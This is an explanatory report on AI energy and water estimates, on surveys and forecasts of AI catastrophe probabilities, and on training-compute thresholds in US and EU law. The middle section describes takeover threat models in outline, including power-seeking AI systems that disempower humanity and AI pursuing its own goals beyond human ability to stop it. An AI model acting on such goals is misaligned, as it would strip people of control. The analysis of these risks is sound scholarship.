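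Agents' electricity use also depends heavily on the user. Another analyst, Simon Couch, put a median Claude Code session at 41 Wh, while Hausfather's median was about 600 Wh. Couch's session used 592,000 tokens and Hausfather's around ten million, so both estimates come to 60 to 70 Wh per million tokens. Hausfather says he is a heavy user, but he is not the only one. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) recorded ten weeks of Claude Code use in an industrial research group, whose 42 sessions averaged about 24 million tokens each.

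Direct energy measurements exist mainly for smaller systems. *AgentStop* (2026) reported that small models on consumer devices used about 3.0 Wh for each failed coding task and 0.35 Wh for each failed web question. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared agent set-ups on 15 combinations of task and hardware. The lightest set-up used the least energy in 11, and the set-up with several agents never used the least. As of late 2026, no company had published measurements for the large agents that most programmers use.

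### Cheap queries, growing totals

De Vries estimated that ChatGPT used 564 MWh a day in 2023 to handle 195 million requests. By July 2025 OpenAI was reporting 2.5 billion prompts a day. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) calculated that these would use 750 MWh a day at 0.3 Wh each. By these estimates, energy per request fell by nine-tenths, but total use rose by a third.

Yet 750 MWh a day is only 0.27 TWh a year, less than a thousandth of what the world's data centres use. Ten million people with Hausfather's habits would need about 11 TWh a year, forty times as much, though nobody knows how many such users there are. The IEA's updated estimate for web search is also small. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts it at less than 4 TWh a year if simple AI queries replaced all conventional searches. Agents, reasoning and video can use hundreds or thousands of times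 more energy per request than simple text.

The IEA estimated that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) put at 28,600 TWh. Consumption by centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%. The agency projects that all data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, almost the same as the 945 TWh it projected a year earlier.

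For the United States, the main source is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Koomey used to work. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimated that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, excluding cryptocurrency mining. They estimate the number of machines in operation from shipments and an assumed lifetime, multiply it by average power per machine, and add cooling and other overheads. Their central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity. They also published how their results change when one assumption changes.

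| Case | Changed assumption | TWh in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Central projection | None | 649 |
| Fewer AI chips | 15% fewer installed | 578 |
| More custom AI chips | 15% more installed | 664 |
| Shorter chip life | 4 years instead of 5 | 590 |
| Busier servers | Utilisation and idle power at 30%, not 20%, when answering users | 782 |
| All low values together | | 521 |
| All high values together | | 843 |

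The busier-servers case changes the result most, and it depends on how companies run their machines, which outsiders cannot see. Shipments are uncertain too. Between releases, the market researchers who supply the data cut their forecast of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half but raised their revenue forecast, because buyers were moving to fewer, more powerful chips. In early 2025, the IEA used a similar method to project about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030.

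The two organisations' current projections are hard to reconcile. If data centres use 950 TWh worldwide in 2030 and 649 TWh in the United States, those in the rest of the world would use about 300 TWh. Their use would then have grown by little more than a third in six years, from roughly 220 TWh in 2024, while American use more than tripled.

Readers can also lose track of what a total covers. Hausfather wrote that credible estimates put AI data centres at around 12% of US electricity use by 2030. The Berkeley figure of 11.8% covers all data centres, including those used for e-mail and banking.

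### A thousand times too much water

Data centres also use water, mostly for cooling and at the power stations that supply them. In *Empire of AI* (2025) the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the population of Cerrillos, a district of about 88,000 people.

Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, found the mistake by dividing the district's supposed consumption by its population. The result was 0.2 litres per person per day, less than anyone needs to drink. Masley set out the check in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* and guessed that someone had confused litres with cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger. Hao and a collaborator in Chile traced the error to a government document with the wrong unit. Hao (2025) published the correction, which says the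 data centre could use more water than all the residents; Google's 5.33 billion litres a year came to 1.045 times the residents' consumption.

A smaller dispute remains over Google's figure, which was the most water the company would be allowed to draw. Masley noted that a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used only about a fifth of its allowance. Hao declined to lower the figure because researchers have not agreed on how much to lower it by, and companies can ask for more water later. Amazon sought a 48% increase for three existing sites in Spain.

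Hao also corrected a claim about AI's worldwide water use. A study from the University of California, Riverside, had projected that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, most of it for power stations that return the water to its source. Only 0.38 to 0.60 billion would evaporate. Hao had written that AI could "consume" the amount withdrawn, and changed the word to "use".

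Another thousandfold discrepancy appeared in 2026, when Fast Company Middle East reported Hausfather's 150 watt-hours per prompt as 150 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an average American home for five days.

### What companies must report

The EU has the stricter rules. Since 2024 its Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report annually on their electricity and water use, reused heat and renewable energy. The EU publishes the results only in aggregate. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and show it to regulators on request. Neither law requires anyone to publish the energy used per query or per token.

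The United States has no national rule requiring data-centre operators to report their electricity use. In April 2026 the EIA told two senators that it planned a mandatory survey, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Its voluntary trials that year asked each company about as few as one site. The senators want hourly and peak consumption as well as annual totals, according to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*. The survey the EIA proposed in November would cover the previous year's use, and the agency would publish only aggregate figures. It is taking public comments before starting this survey, after a lawsuit ended its emergency survey of miners.

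Power companies will report some of the same information. The act adds computing sites to the EIA's yearly form for electricity suppliers. 商傳媒 reported that federal regulators have also approved a requirement that utilities list customers drawing 50 MW or more in a register.

### How far the Bitcoin comparison goes

Both disputes began when outsiders had to fill gaps in the data with assumptions, and in both, writers divided a large estimated total by the number of uses to get a memorable figure. De Vries did this for both Bitcoin payments and chatbot queries. But an extra Bitcoin payment adds almost nothing to the network's consumption, whereas an extra query uses chips that could have served someone else or drawn less power. A per-query figure can therefore help a person judge their own chatbot use, but it is of little use for estimating total consumption without a count of queries by type.

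More efficient machines bring no lasting saving in Bitcoin mining, because the puzzle miners solve gets harder. A more efficient AI chip does the same job with less electricity, and total use rises only if people ask for more or harder work, as they have. Estimates for AI also go out of date faster than those for Bitcoin.

The most important difference between the two disputes is who has the missing data. Bitcoin's hashrate is public, but nobody has a total for its power use. There is no public count of AI queries or tokens, but a few companies have both the counts and the electricity meter readings. Once Google published its method, estimates for ordinary chat could be compared with a measurement. No such measurement exists for agents, although Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could supply one from its own records.

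## Where do probabilities of AI catastrophe come from, and can they guide policy?

The chance that AI causes a catastrophe can't be measured the way a company can meter its electricity use, so every figure for it is somebody's judgement. Some figures come from surveys of researchers, some from forecasting tournaments, and others from individuals, who may simply state a number or may multiply together the probabilities of the steps in an argument. People in the field call such a number a "p(doom)", but they define doom differently. Some mean human extinction, while others also include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of the world.

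### Asking thousands of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the best-known survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its leader, Katja Grace, writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2022 she invited half the authors from two conferences, and 738 people replied, about 17%. For 2023 she and her colleagues added three more conferences and a journal, and offered respondents $50 each. They received 2,778 replies to the 18,459 invitations that arrived, or 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

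To keep the survey short, the software shows most questions to only a random subset of respondents. Most versions of the risk question asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A broader question asked about outcomes of human-level AI that are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Wording | Replies, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Replies, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
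|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human-level AI turns out extremely bad | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet it has the higher median in both years. Grace (2022) suggested that this might be chance, since different people answered each version and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Chance is a poor explanation for the larger 2023 survey, because if the wording made no difference, samples of that size would show a gap between the means as large as 3.2 points less than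 one time in a hundred. Respondents probably find a disaster more believable when the question names its cause.

### How "half of AI researchers" took hold

A median of 10% means that at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more. For the 2022 question about losing control, that was at least 81 people. Speakers and writers then reported this as the view of half of all AI researchers. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* names the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among those who repeated the claim. In a New York Times essay of March 2023, Harari, Harris and a co-author attributed the answer to half of the more than 700 people surveyed, although only 162 had seen the question.

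The slogan also left out the five in six researchers who never replied, and it usually mentioned extinction but not disempowerment. But Sundin's flat "no" is too strong. Among the 559 people who answered the broader question in 2022, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. An accurate slogan would have said "two-fifths to a half of the researchers who replied".

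Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that leading AI scientists in the 2023 survey saw a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. The survey's median for losing control was 10%, and neither that figure nor the 5% median was for extinction alone.

### Did worried people fill in the form?

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She received an invitation and ignored it. She suspects that junior people, and people eager to share their opinions, were more likely to answer.

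Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. She also found that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of superhuman machines also had a median of 5%.

This is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the 5%. People who had hardly considered the question also gave the same answer as everyone else, which makes 5% look like a number people write when they do not know. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal imagines asking a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano erupts within 50 years. The friend says 5%, because anything lower would seem overconfident.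 The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute found that the form of a question can greatly change the answer. When college graduates answered in percentages, they put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 2%. In a follow-up, the institute first told participants that the chance of being killed by lightning was 1 in 300,000, then asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Grace answers that nobody has repeated this result, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a fair defence of the surveys' order of magnitude, but not of the difference between 5% and 1%.

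Newer surveys have not settled the matter. AI Impacts had not published its 2024 results by the end of October 2025, and Grace says that a larger survey from 2025 had a response rate of only 4%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that published estimates run from about zero, from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its survey found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about basic ideas in AI safety. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event a version of the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the AI Impacts median. The difference reflects the sample and the wording more than the risk from AI, because the respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and the question had been changed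 to specify "unimpeded" AI development.

### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Eighty were superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions such as elections and wars. The other 89 were mostly experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. Participants answered 172 questions, argued in teams and could revise their answers. The organisers paid for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Because no one could be paid after an extinction, the organisers rewarded participants on the distant questions for predicting one another's answers.

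The median superforecaster put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The AI experts differed far more among themselves, with a quarter saying 12% or more and a quarter saying 0.25% or less.

Months of paid argument hardly moved either side. The institute then brought together people who were worried about AI and sceptics, and asked them to find the events before 2030 that would change their minds most. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The best event they found was expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point. They disagreed largely about how the world works in general, which no single piece of news about AI could resolve.

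By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported how the forecasts had scored. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
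| Score on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, including those on climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both beat a sample of the educated public by a wide margin, but individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed current trends would continue. More important for the dispute about extinction, participants who did well on the near-term questions were no more or less worried about the long term than those who did badly.

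Whether the superforecasters' 0.38% is far too low depends on how they reached it. Suppose someone thought there was a 75% chance of very powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.5% chance that it would then kill everyone. Multiplying these gives about 0.38%. Faster progress can raise the 75% to at most 100%, which lifts the result only to 0.5%. To reach the experts' 3%, this forecaster would have to change their mind about what powerful AI would do, and exam scores are little evidence of that.

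The institute has since moved towards questions it can score sooner. It launched a standing panel of experts in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that members spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The panel's first three rounds covered AI progress, scientific discovery, and the adoption and social effects of AI.

A survey average can easily be mistaken for a probability. The institute asked panel members to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world matched a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The report first presented this predicted share as the chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

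### Multiplying the steps

Some individuals explain how they reached their estimates. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The right-hand columns below show how the overall probability changes if the probability of every step but the last moves by ten percentage points.

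| Step | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI that plans and acts strategically becomes feasible | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% |
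| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 2% | 12% |

Few people could say whether the probability of the third step should be 30% or 50%, yet shifts of that size change the result sixfold. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. The table is still useful because critics can see which step to dispute.

Splitting an event into steps can also make its estimated probability too low. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won it. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance at each later stage should be above 50%. Carlsmith's method can account for this, but only if the person estimating the fifth step really imagines a world in which the first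 four have happened.

Authors also choose which of their numbers to publish. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that people in AI safety tended to give the public the low end of their range, which then anchored everyone else.

### What Christiano's "high risk" commits him to

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback and later headed the US government's AI Safety Institute. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In November he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as one individual against the US military.

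When Paul Christiano says "high risk", he could mean 10% or 60%. He was more specific in Wells (2026), *Driverless*, which reported his view that the chance of catastrophe is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in a podcast interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

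These statements are consistent, because a 50% chance over three years works out at about 21% a year if the risk is spread evenly, which is "significantly more" than 10%. They go further than what he said in 2023, when he put the chance of a takeover at 22% with realistic efforts to prevent it and about 50% with none, but did not say that one was near. That year he also asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, because he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

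A reader who finds Christiano's 50% estimate and a sceptic's 1% equally plausible should favour the sceptic by about two to one if three years pass at full speed without a takeover. One year without a takeover would be very weak evidence against the 10% figure, because it would move the odds only from even to 11 to 10. If the companies slow down, the 50% estimate will not be tested, because it applies only if they continue at full speed.

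Another of his claims is easier to check. He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, would arrive within a year if the industry does not slow down. People will be able to see by late 2027 whether it has. He also wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep the results from being stolen, which he thinks would take months and perhaps a year.

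Press coverage made Christiano's statements firmer. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) turned "more like 10% than 1%" into "about 10%", although any probability above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1% when compared by ratio. The headline also gave his OpenAI role, while the article noted that he spoke as a private citizen. In Wells's subtitle, AI would "probably kill most of us". Christiano had said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, and the most likely of many causes can have a probability well below half.

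### No reference class, no theory, no scores

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made the strongest attack on all such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argued that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

An insurer predicts accidents from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using the industrial revolution and animal extinctions, but neither provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

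A tested theory can sometimes make up for missing records. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technical progress and government behavior, which no equations describe. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are nearly certain of disaster. It argues that the book relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute.

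A forecaster's record can show whether they exaggerate tiny risks only if it includes a very large number of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead, judges would need to score about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another, while the persuasion tournament has scored 38 questions.

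Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe tend to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so a cautious forecaster will round up. They conclude that a guess without an explanation is not good enough to justify restrictions, because governments must be able to justify them to the people they restrict.

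### Does refusing to give a number avoid one?

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus who had earlier worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024) argued that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk, and that some policies suit a range of risk estimates. Hickman asked how much the restrictions would increase the risk and what range of estimates the policies would suit.

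Narayanan and Kapoor came close to stating a figure of their own. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, had called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom), or probability of AI catastrophe, was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which implies a cutoff for optimism of about 0.015%.

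Grace argues that a government's decision to rush or regulate a technology is already a bet on its benefits and harms, so officials who ignore researchers' guesses are relying on their own. This is true, but the decision implies only that officials put the risk above or below some level, not that they assign it a particular probability. A later section explains how to calculate that level.

Hickman's best evidence concerned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 the forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. The example shows that a crowd can give useful warning of an event with few precedents, but these forecasts could be checked within weeks, which is not possible for forecasts of extinction.

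Hickman also argued that numbers let people see where they disagree. In one of her examples, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at about one in a million and sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the sceptic's starting figure should have been at least ten times higher. Nobody could have caught this mistake if she had written "very unlikely". The mistake is also evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that few people can handle very small probabilities, because Hickman works with forecasts for a living.

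Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring still holds. Hickman hoped that forecasters who were right about AI progress would also be better judges of its dangers, but the tournament's results so far show no such link. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who did use these numbers should trust superforecasters over AI experts has held up badly, because a year later the scores showed that the superforecasters were worse than the experts at judging AI progress.

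Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is also broader than their argument. A single p(doom) cannot justify a policy, but such estimates can still be useful. The surveys showed that some people who work on AI are worried about it, contrary to a common belief. A sharp rise in one forecaster's number, such as Christiano's, is a reason to ask what that person has seen. Christiano points to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. Conditional figures are more useful. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a proposed measure would change the risk, and that it is unclear how a p(doom) accounts for cause and effect. Separate figures for racing ahead and for slowing down at least address that question, even if both are guesses.

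### What reaches officials

Unlike most officials, Khan has given a figure of her own. Officials more often hear other people's figures, which suddenly reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a post with over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hubinger's figure beside those of better-known people.

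| Source | Figure | Event | Period reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction | ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction | none |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |
| Christiano | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | one year |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | extinction or disempowerment | none, or 100 years |
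| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | human extinction | by 2100 |

The estimates in the top rows describe different events over different periods, though they sound like agreement when quoted one after another. Axios observed that people inside an AI lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it like a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". This is conceptual use in Weiss's sense, because the figures helped to shift the debate about AI from jobs and power bills to survival. They did not determine what policy should follow. Sanders wants a ban, Christiano wants a halt to work on algorithms until security improves, and Hubinger, who thinks the chance of extinction is over 10%, works for a company that is still building the technology.

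## How did the amount of computing used in training become a legal threshold?

Lawmakers who wanted to oversee the most powerful AI models before release needed a quantity that developers could count, because officials can't use an estimate such as a 10% chance of catastrophe to check a new model when its training starts. From 2023 they settled on training compute, counted in FLOP (arithmetic operations).

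### Why lawmakers chose an input

Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, but its developer knows roughly how much compute training will take because it has to secure the chips in advance. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos wrote that lawmakers rely on compute mainly because it lets them identify potentially dangerous systems early, though imperfectly. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises the choice but says compute appealed to officials because they could measure it and easily turn it into rules. US export controls already restricted chips by their processing power and the speed of the connections between them.

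There were also few alternatives to compute as a measure. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI safety laws, called it "sort of the best thing we have" in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* The article gave the American threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", but the threshold is the total number of operations used in training. Reaching that speed would take about 320 billion of the chips that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4.

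### Two thresholds, ten times apart

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. He used a Korean War-era law to make companies tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

The order contains no explanation of the 10^26 threshold. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* reported that the testing rules would apply to models significantly more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was roughly five times that. State senator Scott Wiener, who put the same number in a California bill in 2024, wrote to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that it excluded models that, on current evidence, "lack the ability to cause critical harm". The number marked the limit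 of what people had already tested, and nobody had evidence that danger began there.

European negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act that December and set the threshold at 10^25. The European Commission said this would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But exceeding it creates only a presumption of "systemic risk", which the developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The drafters wrote in the preamble that compute was one approximation of a model's capabilities and that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improved.

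Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million and one of 10^26 about $100 million. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than the drafters of its AI Act expected. In 2023 the Commission had named two models above the Act's 10^25 threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch AI counted at least 33, from 12 developers, of which only Mistral was European.

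### Revoked in Washington, copied in the states

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In February Elon Musk's xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) placed above 10^26. The federal rule therefore ended before any model known to exceed its threshold was released, though companies may have reported training runs in progress.

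California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Wiener's bill in September 2024, arguing that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, with the same 10^26 threshold. Developers above the threshold must publish information about each new model and report critical incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal draft largely shared these states' definition of a frontier model.

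The European Commission kept its threshold and issued guidelines in July 2025 on how to count compute towards it. Developers must include the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, and they are allowed an error of up to 30% in their estimate. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

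| Measure | Threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and a cost of $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Enacted, applies from January 2027 |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | None (a classified test of cyber abilities) | In force, voluntary |
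| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | 10^26, with higher tiers set by revenue and spending | Proposed in Congress |

Trump's June 2026 order dropped compute altogether. Agencies are to decide which models it covers by testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) called this a sturdier foundation than Biden's order. The test measures ability directly, but agencies can apply it only once a model exists, and outsiders cannot examine it because it is classified.

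Three proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act keeps the familiar threshold of 10^26 FLOP, at least in the version that the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) described in July. Any developer that starts training a model above that threshold would have to publish reports on it, whatever its revenue, and companies that spend over $1 billion or $10 billion on AI development would have further duties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let officials make companies accept limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is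 the most obvious such input, so the government could cap it under this draft, whereas existing laws use it only to decide who has duties.

### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

Many developers publish no total, so outsiders have to work it out. One method in Epoch AI's *Estimation* starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds of training

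Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that they achieve. It is typically 30% to 50% for large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

OpenAI has never published a total for GPT-4. In July 2023 the chip analysts Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, described how the company had built it, drawing on many unnamed sources. Reposts such as *GPT-4 Tokens* gave the training details as about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, 90 to 100 days and 32% to 36% utilisation. An A100's peak speed is 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second. With 95 days and 35% utilisation:

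25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.35 × (95 × 86,400) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The next table changes these inputs.

| Case | Total, × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Inputs above | 2.2 |
| 32% utilisation for 90 days | 1.9 |
| 36% utilisation for 100 days | 2.4 |
| 50% utilisation | 3.2 |
| Half as many chips | 1.1 |
| Half as many chips at 30% utilisation | 0.96 |
| All chips at full theoretical speed | 6.4 |

GPT-4 therefore stays above the EU's threshold unless two of the inputs are well off, and it stays below the American one even at an impossible 100% utilisation. The inputs are the weak point of the estimate, because the published figures that seem to confirm them go back to the same reports. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) puts GPT-4 at 57 million chip-hours, which is exactly 25,000 chips for 95 days, but its data came from Epoch,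 which relied on second-hand reporting.

Epoch gives each estimate a 90% range, which extends a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25, so a factor of 31 gives a range from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, which includes both legal thresholds. The range in the table is far narrower because it is based on the assumption that the leaked details were roughly right.

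When a developer discloses the size of its model and training data, Epoch prefers to count the operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. The largest version of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Apertus* (2025) gives the developers' own figure, 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP.

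For the most secretive companies, Epoch estimates training compute from a model's test scores, based on the scores of models whose compute is known. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 1.5 × 10^25 operations, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. That error would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

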